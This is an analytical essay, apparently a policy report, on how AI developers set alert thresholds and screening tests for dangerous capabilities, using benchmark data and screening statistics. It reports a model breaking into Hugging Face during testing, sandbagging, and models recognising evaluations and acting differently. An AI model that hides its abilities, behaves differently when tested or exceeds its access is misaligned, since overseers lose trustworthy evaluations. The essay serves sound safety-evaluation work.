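The template leaves the threshold blank but calls for a figure significantly below the scores of both the experts and the reference models. Suppose a company fills in 50%, which is 29 points below the experts and about 7 below GPT-4o. A new model that scores 46% stays exempt if it meets the other conditions. One that scores 53% triggers the stricter measures, even though it is worse at this task than GPT-4o, which the public could already use in 2024. A company well behind the frontier can reasonably accept this in exchange for a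 simple way of knowing when its exemption has ended.

A leading developer could not use the same threshold, because every model it trained would cross it. It would have to set its threshold below the expert score, and the reference scores give some idea of how far below. OpenAI released o1-preview four months after GPT-4o, and it scored 15.7 points higher. A developer that tested about every four months and wanted to catch a model before it matched the experts would therefore have needed a margin of at least 16 points, which gives an alert threshold of 63%. GPT-4o would have stayed below that threshold, while o1-preview would have crossed it about six points short of the expert score, leaving some time for deeper tests.

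With a margin of only 5 points, the alert threshold would have been 74%, and o1-preview would have passed without further testing. Its successor could then have overtaken the experts before anyone looked more closely. Even a 16-point margin may be too small, since the next jump could be larger than the last. The next section explains how to choose a cut-off statistically, which also requires accounting for false alarms.

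How close a model comes to expert level also depends on the benchmark. METR's template lists a second laboratory test, BioLP-Bench, in which the model has to find the mistake in a protocol without being given answer choices.

| Benchmark | Average expert | GPT-4o | GPT-4o as a share of the expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 57.4% | 73% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | 20% | 52% |

GPT-4o scores fairly close to experts on ProtocolQA but only about half as high as they do on BioLP-Bench. One likely reason is that ProtocolQA is multiple choice, so a model can guess. An alert threshold of 50% would be cautious on ProtocolQA, but on BioLP-Bench it would be well above the average expert's score, so it would be useless as a warning. The developer has to set a separate threshold for each benchmark.

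### Why a low score proves more than a high one

A model can't supply part of an attack if it lacks the skill that part requires. Having that skill doesn't mean it can supply the rest, because the attack also requires other skills that the model may lack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, likewise says that a poor result on some of the company's evaluations can help show that a model is still short of a capability threshold, but a good result does not prove that the model has reached it.

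OpenAI's risk tiers show how this can happen. Its lowest tier for chemical and biological weapons includes models that troubleshoot common laboratory failures. The next tier covers models that give novices meaningful help with known threats, including accurate and successful troubleshooting that a non-specialist could not easily get elsewhere. A model that fails a test like ProtocolQA is probably in the lowest tier, but models in either tier might score well on it.

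Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. A model with that ability would reach the alert threshold 95% of the time, and a model without it 40% of the time. If the new model scores below the threshold, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 1%, which nearly rules it out. If it reaches the threshold, the chance rises only to 21%. A high score is therefore a good reason to test further, but it doesn't justify announcing that the model could help build a weapon, because the model still probably lacks the ability.

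A low score is less reassuring when evaluators do a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities. If poor prompting meant that a dangerous model would reach the threshold only 60% of the time, with everything else unchanged, a model with a low score would still have a 7% chance of being dangerous. Under METR's template, a failed task therefore counts as evidence only after a serious effort to get the model to succeed. OpenAI treats the ability its evaluators elicit on a single occasion as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, so even its rule-out evidence is valid only for a limited time.

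Developers also have to decide what to do while a high score remains unexplained. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had. The company then pays for safeguards the model may not need, but it does not have to wait for proof of danger, which might come only after someone had misused the model.

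### How near, and how reliable

New models usually beat older ones on some benchmark, so a developer that escalated after every improvement would run deep evaluations almost constantly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests basing the decision mainly on how close the model might be to a threshold and how reliably its benchmark scores predict real abilities and risk. A developer can accept a modest gain without deeper evaluation when the model is far from the threshold, but only if the benchmark is good enough to show that it is.

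There are several reasons to doubt test scores. Cyber evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. These exercises cover only some aspects of a real attack. The Forum adds that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and that they may run and score the same benchmark differently.

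METR's list of reference scores includes results from eyeballvul, a benchmark on which models search real software for security flaws. The score combines the share of the flaws that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer and generally more capable model, scored 13.1%. Opus may have been slightly better at this task, or the benchmark may have been unable to separate the two. Either way, a developer would be unwise to conclude from a one-point difference that a model was safe, or that it needed three weeks of expert attention.

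The two questions are not independent, because the developer usually estimates the distance to the threshold with the same benchmark whose reliability is in doubt. If a model scores 20 points below the expert level on a test that poorly predicts how much the model would help in a real laboratory, the gap is little reassurance. It therefore makes sense to ask about reliability first. If the benchmark is unreliable, the developer can try a better screening evaluation before running a deep one. If no better one exists, it should escalate even when the score appears to be well below the threshold.

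### How six developers use screening results

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, G42, the coding start-up Magic and Shanghai AI Laboratory all distinguish an early warning from a fuller assessment. They differ on what counts as a warning and what a warning triggers.

| Developer | What the developer looks for first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A preset score on automated "scalable evaluations" | "Deep dives", such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations |
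| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold on early warning evaluations | A closer assessment against the capability threshold |
| Microsoft | Frontier-level results on general benchmarks, used as leading indicators | A deeper assessment that rates each dangerous ability from low to critical |
| G42 | Preliminary evaluations that fail to rule out a dangerous ability | In-depth evaluations with more elicitation |
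| Magic | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark | A full set of danger tests and planned safeguards, before substantial further development or public release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A yellow line, set below a red line for intolerable risk | Stronger safeguards and controlled release; at the red line, suspension |

Microsoft's leading indicators are general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it regards as precursors of the dangerous ones. Microsoft therefore doesn't have to run a separate screening test for every harm domain. But a model with ordinary general abilities and unusual skill in biology might never reach the deeper assessment. METR's template covers that case with its separate benchmarks for dangerous abilities and its condition about training data.

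G42 sensibly moves on to in-depth evaluation unless the preliminary results rule the danger out, so an unclear result leads to more testing. But its rule does not specify how much evidence is enough to rule a danger out, so an evaluator who is easily satisfied could end the process early.

Magic's trigger is the easiest for an outsider to check, but it is out of date. The company chose 50% in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8%, according to METR's template. That score covers only problems published between April and June 2024. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, so 50% can be easier or harder to reach depending on which months a company includes. Magic also planned to develop its detailed tests only as its models approached dangerous capabilities. A company that waits until a model reaches the trigger before designing the deeper evaluation may have to delay the model for months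 or be tempted to rush the work.

Shanghai AI Laboratory calls for safeguards when a model crosses its yellow line, whereas most of the others call for a further test at the comparable point. In 2025, it assessed a range of leading models and found that none had crossed a red line. In biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line, and it said that settling this would take detailed threat modeling and deeper assessment.

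Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for models that would help attackers enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe expected harm. It also has an alert threshold, which serves as an early warning. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold after solving 6 of the 12 hard challenges on the company's benchmark of key cyber skills. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, solved 11 of the 12, but it solved none of 13 new, harder challenges from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability threshold.

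The rule-out evidence in that case came from a harder test. The original benchmark could no longer provide any because the model had solved 11 of its 12 challenges. Replacing it was reasonable, since the capability threshold describes help with real attacks, not a particular set of puzzles. But a company that responds to every high score with a harder test could postpone an unwelcome finding for a long time. The new test is convincing only if a model would need to solve such challenges to cause the harm, and the company should make that argument before it sees the score.

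On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after recent internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, the higher of its two cyber thresholds. It tightened its controls on Astra at that point, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On September 1, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold: with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

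### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's two-stage approach may soon change. It comes from the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated that April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with the pace of releases, as companies increasingly update models without fully retraining them.

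In August 2026 the company said it needed an approach that went beyond that framework. By then one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A framework built mainly around release decisions offers little protection against such an accident. The existing rules did require safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, but the company first had to recognize that a model was dangerous enough to need them.

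In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify its practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI did not appear to have published a full replacement for its 2025 framework by the end of that month. If the replacement follows these statements, OpenAI will need screening scores earlier, to decide whether to continue training as well as whether to release a finished model.

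### Fixed numbers or overall judgement

When a cutoff score is published, outsiders can check whether a model reached it, staff can prepare for it, and a manager eager to launch can't easily reinterpret it. But of the twelve policies METR compared, only Magic's and xAI's rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they can be applied flexibly to different models while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. OpenAI sets cutoff scores for its automated tests in advance, but decides whether a model has crossed the capability threshold through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

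Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail, before it tests a model, which evaluations will decide whether the model has passed a threshold. There are good reasons to admit this. A company that named a benchmark in 2024 might by now be committed to one that every new model passes, and its staff would spend time explaining away alarms that nobody believed. Anthropic had also found that some of its earlier evaluations could not demonstrate the margin its policy required, so a precise number based on them would have been misleading.

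Judgement can also lead a company to be more cautious than its test scores require. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research because of its overall rate of progress. It had not found that any particular model met the threshold, and no benchmark score would have required the declaration.

Judgement can also err by underestimating a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that required monitoring for every model above a certain score might have covered it, if the score was low enough and someone had run the test. OpenAI's new requirement for models of Sol's capability or higher is roughly this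 kind of rule.

Pachocki has since become the most prominent advocate of a shared numerical limit. On November 22, 2026, he proposed that leading developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on text held back from training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it described as transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4's to a choice among about 2.5.

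Such small differences accompanied large changes in what the models could do, and the specific changes would have been hard to predict. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Perplexity therefore does not provide the first two steps in building an alert threshold, which are describing a danger and identifying a task it requires. It could still serve as a general alarm that prompts a developer to look for new abilities in every domain.

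He listed other weaknesses himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Letting a model reason at length before answering greatly increases its abilities but leaves its perplexity unchanged. And as a model approaches the unknown limit of how predictable text is, ever smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a cap set slightly too low would allow a great deal of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. When OpenAI's leaders took up the proposal on November 30, they too suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported.

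Separating the decision to test a model further from the decision that it is dangerous makes much of this dispute easier to resolve. A test score is enough to justify further testing, because a wrong decision wastes only a few weeks of expert time. Finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold can delay a major product, and missing that it has can expose the public to an attack. No single benchmark can support such a consequential decision, so evaluators have to use judgement. Developers should publish alert thresholds before they test a model, give each one an expiry date, and publicly explain any replacement. Anthropic could do this without claiming to know in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model is dangerous.

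Reaching the alert threshold must also trigger a definite action. The Decoder noted that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not increase the overall risk. A critical post from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how confident the company needed to be that the safeguards would work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An exact alert threshold would not answer that objection, but it would at least oblige the company to run the deeper tests.

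## Setting the cut-off between missed dangers and wasted effort

If a developer sets its alert threshold too high, it will release dangerous models without examining them closely. If it sets the threshold too low, its experts will spend most of their time on harmless models. Doctors face the same choice when they decide which result on a cheap blood test warrants a biopsy, and the arithmetic of medical screening also applies to AI models.

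### Screening as a diagnostic test

In this section, a model counts as dangerous if it is above the capability threshold and safe otherwise. The sensitivity of a screening evaluation is the share of dangerous models that it flags. Its specificity is the share of safe models that it passes. The base rate is the share of screened models that are dangerous.

Suppose developers screen 1,000 models, of which 5% are dangerous, using a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this section unless a source is named.)

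| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 45 | 285 | 330 |
| Passed | 5 | 665 | 670 |

The developers escalate 330 of the 1,000 models, and only 45 of those (13.6%) are dangerous. Of the 670 models they pass, 5 (0.75%) are dangerous. Screening has cut the expert work by two thirds but missed 5 of the 50 dangerous models.

Most of the alarms in this example are false because dangerous models are rare. This point comes from medicine, though *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* and similar work apply it to policing. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools for predicting violence, cites the statisticians Altman and Bland, who found that even a good test gives many false alarms when a condition is rare. It adds that the main validation studies of pretrial risk tools rarely report what share of the people flagged as high-risk were flagged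 correctly. AI developers would need the equivalent figure for their models to judge whether their alert thresholds are sensible.

The base rate also determines how far a pass can be trusted. The table below uses the same test throughout and changes only the share of models that are dangerous.

| Base rate | Share escalated | Dangerous among escalated | Dangerous among passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
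| 5% | 33% | 13.6% | 0.75% |
| 20% | 42% | 43% | 3.4% |

As a developer's models approach the capability threshold, more of them will be dangerous, so passing the same test becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe. The developer can't assume that a benchmark score it relied on two years ago is still good enough.

Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes this trade-off in systems that flag a person as a suspect when enough attributes match. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but misses more true targets. Raising an alert threshold has the same effect. Reducing both errors at once requires a better test.

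### When a deep evaluation is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given its screening score, and q the chance that a deep evaluation would find the danger. Let L be the loss that the developer would avoid by finding it, and C the cost of the evaluation, including any delay to the release. The developer pays C whatever the result. It avoids L only if the model is dangerous and the evaluation finds this out, which happens with probability p × q. It should therefore escalate when

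p × q × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (q × L).

If q is 0.8 and L is 100 times C, the developer should escalate any model with more than a 1.25% chance of being dangerous. In the first example, the chance is 13.6% for flagged models and 0.75% for passed models, so screening saves effort because only the flagged models need deeper testing. If L is 1,000 times C, the cut-off drops to 0.125%. The chance for passed models is now six times the cut-off, so the developer should test every model deeply. Screening could still help the developer decide which model to test first.

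With these error rates, screening is useful only if L is between about 9 and 170 times C. Below that range, a deep evaluation isn't justified even for a flagged model, and above it, one is justified for every model, flagged or not.

Suppose a deep evaluation costs $2 million, including the delay, and an attack would cause $200 billion in damage, the scale Anthropic's first policy used to define a catastrophe. If releasing a dangerous model without added safeguards would lead to such an attack one time in a thousand, and safeguards would prevent it, then L is $200 million, or 100 times C. If the chance is one in a hundred, L is $2 billion, or 1,000 times C. Nobody has measured this probability, yet it can determine whether screening makes sense at all.

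The inequality is a simple case of the value of information, a concept from decision theory. A test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. If a developer will install the same safeguards whatever its experts find, the evaluation prevents no loss, however dangerous the model is. Some developers install safeguards as a precaution, and this can be the better choice if the safeguards are less of a burden than the evaluation and the delay.

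The 0.75% figure is an average, and models just below the alert threshold are more likely to be dangerous than those far below it. The developer should therefore set the threshold at the score where p equals the cut-off. Suppose that lowering the threshold by a few points raises sensitivity from 90% to 97% but reduces specificity from 70% to 50%. For every 1,000 models, developers would run about 194 more deep evaluations and find 2.8 more dangerous models, or one for every 69 extra evaluations. If L is 100 times C, lowering the threshold is worthwhile, so the original threshold was too high.

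### Screening in several steps

A developer can also save effort within the screening stage. Anthropic's first policy allowed evaluators to start with a simple multiple-choice test and run a more thorough one only if the model did well. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice of running part of a large benchmark and completing it if the first results come close to an area of concern.

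Testing in two steps saves money, but it misses a dangerous model if either test does. If the tests each have 90% sensitivity and their errors are independent, together they catch only 81% of dangerous models.

Developers can also be too quick to dismiss a flag when the model passes a second test. Suppose the developer in the original example gives a flagged model another test with the same error rates, and the model passes. The chance that it is dangerous drops from 13.6% to 2.2%. That is still above the 1.25% cut-off, so the developer should go ahead with the deep evaluation. The 2.2% figure assumes that the two tests have independent errors, which is unlikely if evaluators use the same prompts and tools for both.

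### Measurement error

A score of 60% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.096), because a different hundred questions would have produced a somewhat different score. If the alert threshold is 55%, a model that would score 60% on an unlimited number of such questions will fall below the threshold on about 13% of 100-question tests. Halving the margin would take 400 questions.

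The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same text are not, because a model that misunderstands the text may get all of them wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller analyzed two popular evaluations and found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. A margin of 10 points could then grow to 30. Miller recommends that developers publish the number of questions and the standard error next to each score.

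According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. This is a problem for any developer that clears a new model because it scored slightly below one already judged safe.

Small tests need a different way to calculate the margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One of its examples is a set of 20 tasks in which an AI agent spells out strings of letters using one tool per letter. The formula breaks down completely when a model fails every task, because it gives a margin of error of zero.

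In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 hard cyber challenges. If those challenges were a random sample of similar ones, a model that can solve 20% of them would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. The result is evidence of limited ability, but it doesn't rule out a 20% success rate, which could be enough for an attacker who can try many targets.

### False alarms across several harm domains

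Developers usually screen for more than one kind of harm. Suppose a model is safe in four harm domains, and the developer screens it in each with a specificity of 70%. If the errors are independent, the model has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of passing all four screens and a 76% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. To reduce the chance of a false alarm to 30%, the developer would need a specificity of about 91% in every domain. If the developer achieved this by raising its alert thresholds, it would miss more of the models that are dangerous.

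Errors in different domains are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model with strong general abilities tends to score well on everything. If all four screens always made the same mistakes, a safe model would have only a 30% chance of setting off any false alarms, but each one that did would set off all four. The average is 1.2 false alarms per safe model whether the errors are independent or identical.

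The 76% figure therefore makes the problem look worse than it is. A false alarm in cyber calls for only a cyber evaluation, not all four. The developer should apply the inequality to each domain, because the cost of testing and the possible loss differ between domains, and should not raise every threshold just because most models trigger something. If it has too few experts to investigate every alarm, it has to rank them, which a later section covers.

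### Sizing the safety margin

The cut-off also has to allow for improvement in the model after a test. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold, the developer keeps improving it until the next scheduled test, and the improvement continues while experts carry out the deep evaluation. The safety margin must cover all the improvement over that period.

Anthropic's first policy followed this reasoning. It called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute and set a sixfold margin. The effective compute of a model just below the threshold at one test could grow fourfold before the next, leaving room for another 1.5-fold increase while evaluators worked. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as assumed earlier, evaluators have about eight weeks.

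The same calculation works for a fixed schedule. If a developer tests every six months and a deep evaluation takes one month, the margin has to cover seven months of growth, which is 15^(7/12), or about 4.9-fold. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, matching the speed-up METR measured in Anthropic's benchmark scores, the margin would need to be about 20-fold. At that pace, keeping a sixfold margin would require testing about every three months.

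For a benchmark, the developer can add up the allowances in points. In the earlier ProtocolQA example, the experts scored 79%, and subtracting 16 points for one release's worth of progress gave an alert threshold of 63%, with no allowance for measurement error. On a 100-question test, a model whose true score is 63% will score at least 8 points lower roughly one time in twenty. Subtracting another 8 points for this error gives a threshold of 55%, which GPT-4o's score of 57.4% would have crossed. A model with a true score of only 50% would also cross it by chance about 18% of the time. An allowance for better prompting and tools after release would lower the threshold further and cause more false alarms.

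Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines alert thresholds in much the same way. They are meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment, and Google may adjust the thresholds or test more often if faster progress makes the margin inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored similar wording 10% for evaluation frequency because the company had not explained what the margin was or what determined how often it tested. Google's current description doesn't give the margin's size either.

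Google may also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model proves to be far from the critical level. That makes sense, because a false alarm is evidence that the threshold was too low. But a developer that raises its threshold after every false alarm could gradually use up the safety margin below the critical level. Anthropic's first policy was stricter. After an overly cautious alarm, the company had to build new evaluations and update the policy before it resumed training.

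A margin is also of little use without tests that work at the right level of difficulty. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how late evaluators would notice that AI had crossed a danger threshold. In the model, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI advances one unit per time step. With good tests at every level, evaluators notice the crossing after half a step on average. With tests that detect danger at a quarter of that rate, they take 1.5 steps and have just under a 10% chance of never noticing.

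The researchers then made the tests above level 6 much less sensitive, as if evaluators had run out of resources to design hard ones. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rose to 40% for the weaker set of tests and was about 10% for the stronger set. When they also raised the threshold to a level where testing was already poor, the chance exceeded 80% for both sets.

In Bova and colleagues' model, lowering the threshold helps because more of the tests are then above it, which gives evaluators more chances to notice that an AI system has crossed it. The model can't be used to decide how low a threshold should be, because it uses illustrative numbers and assumes that false alarms never happen. It does show why a developer needs tests above the capability threshold as well as below it.

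### Checking how many dangers the screen misses

All these calculations require an estimate of sensitivity. When there are thousands of cases, evaluators can check that estimate by having experts examine some of the cases that passed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did this for a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations and found 6 that involved suicide or self-harm. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all 6.

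The study then applied the rule of three: if a failure never occurs in n cases, its true rate is below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%. The clinicians also reviewed 318 conversations that fell just short of the usual cut-off for review and found no missed cases, which gives a limit of 0.94% for that group. Checking cases near the cut-off is a good way to find out whether it is misplaced.

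AI developers could run deep evaluations on a random sample of the models they pass, and on a few that score just below the alert threshold. But they have far fewer cases. If ten passed models all proved safe, the true share of dangerous ones among such models could still be as high as about 26%. Showing that the share was below 0.75% would take about 400 deep evaluations that found no dangerous models. Finding a miss would still be useful, but developers will have to estimate sensitivity largely by judgement. A later section explains why sensitivity may be lower than they expect.

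### Whether guesses can set a cut-off

The obvious objection to the inequality is that p and L are guesses. No one has seen a biological attack made possible by an AI model, so there is no record for calculating how often a release would lead to one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, say the key argument against basing decisions on risk is that risk is hard to estimate. They add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce the low estimate it wants.

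Even industries with long accident records disagree about what risk is acceptable. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators also treat large accidents as disproportionately bad. The Dutch limit for nuclear power, for example, falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold. A developer that took the same view would set L much higher for a pandemic than for many small attacks that kill as many people in total.

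A developer can't avoid these judgements by refusing to write them down. Koessler and colleagues similarly point out that companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model. A developer's directors can use the inequality to work out what the company has assumed, and they may disagree with it. If a developer declines to run a $2 million evaluation on a model that its own staff think has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and q is 0.8, it is acting as if finding the danger would avoid a loss of less than $125 million.

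This reply shows that every cut-off implies some values for p and L, but it doesn't make anyone's guesses more accurate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. For example, they suggest that a high estimate should trigger additional in-depth evaluations, possibly by outsiders.

The developer also doesn't need precise values. In the first example, screening was the right policy whether L was 20 or 150 times C. For pandemic-scale harms, a reasonable person could easily put L above that range. The developer should then run deep evaluations even on models that pass the screen, unless it can find a much more sensitive screen. If L is 1,000 times C and specificity is still 70%, sensitivity must exceed 98% before the developer can safely rely on a pass.

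Koessler and colleagues suggest making a convenient estimate less likely by using more assessors, including outsiders, and giving each a single step of the attack. For a biological weapon, separate people might estimate how much the model helps with the idea, acquisition, production and release. None of them would directly estimate the number that determines whether the company can launch.

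## How a cheap test can pass a dangerous model

The worked example in the previous section assumed that a screening evaluation flags 90% of dangerous models. Developers rarely have enough cases to check this rate, and several common problems can make the true rate lower. If the test flagged only 82%, it would pass 9 of the 50 dangerous models instead of 5, and the chance that a passed model is dangerous would rise from 0.75% to 1.3%. Because this is just above the 1.25% cut-off, the developer should then run deep evaluations even on models that pass.

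### Too little computation

An AI agent works on a task by writing text, running commands and reading the results, and each step uses tokens. Evaluators cap the number of tokens to save money. If the agent is still working when it reaches the cap, it fails the task, even if it would have succeeded an hour later.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect on cyber tasks by estimating the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that this length was about 2 hours for the leading models with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest ones first.

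A developer can miss an alert solely because the test's token budget is too small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the alert threshold were 20%, the model would pass with the smaller budget but go on to deep evaluation with the larger one.

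The effect varies widely between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger budgets than evaluators normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
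| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro look small partly because evaluators already allow millions of tokens on them. AISI found an improvement of about 25% on both tests when the limit rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within the usual 16,000 tokens.

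AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools for checking their answers, extra computation raised their scores by 15.5 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when the testers didn't. A hacker often gets this kind of feedback from the target within seconds, while someone growing a virus may wait days. A test with a small budget is therefore probably more likely to miss a danger in cyber than in biology.

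Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones. In a relative capability assessment with a small budget, a new model and an old one may therefore perform about the same, even though the new model would do much better than the old one if both had more tokens.

Evaluators can address this by running the test at several token budgets and checking whether the score is still rising at the largest. If it is, the score is only a lower bound. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its cyber suite would cost roughly $3,550, which is still cheap for a screening evaluation. But each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so every further gain costs twice as much as the one before. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on two simulated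 attacks, found no plateau.

A developer has to limit what it spends on testing, and a sensible limit is the amount a plausible attacker would spend. Even then, the attacker may have resources the evaluators lack. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government that holds data on undisclosed software flaws.

### Refusals

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline to answer questions in a biology test, and a scoring program will usually count each refusal as a failure. Some developers therefore keep a version with reduced refusals, which they may also fine-tune on the dangerous skill. According to the Frontier Model Forum, even attackers with few resources can get around a model's refusals by tricking it or training it further.

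If a model still refuses some questions, evaluators can count those refusals as correct answers. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's September 2026 model, quotes the company's explanation that it does this to get a conservative upper bound. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its plain score is 50% and its adjusted score is 70%. With an alert threshold of 55%, only the adjusted score leads to further testing.

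The drawback is that a model will appear more capable when it has only become more cautious. According to the commentary, this probably explains the few large jumps in Astra's results. If developers published the refusal rate next to the score, readers could tell caution from ability.

Training a model to stop refusing doesn't always restore its full ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that if developers train only against open refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. Evaluators would then see no refusals, and the model would appear to be weak at biology.

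### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month, contains a larger rise. The rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The companies measured awareness in different ways, so the figures don't show which model was more aware.

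Developers have reported similar findings in 2026. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the problem among the limits of its alignment results. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found the model remarked on tests more often than the company's other recent models. One measurement showed the opposite, but Anthropic thought it was mistaken.

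Counting remarks misses any model that notices a test without mentioning it, so Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

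This shows that models can recognise tests when someone asks them to. Whether they behave differently as a result is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did, and an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test.

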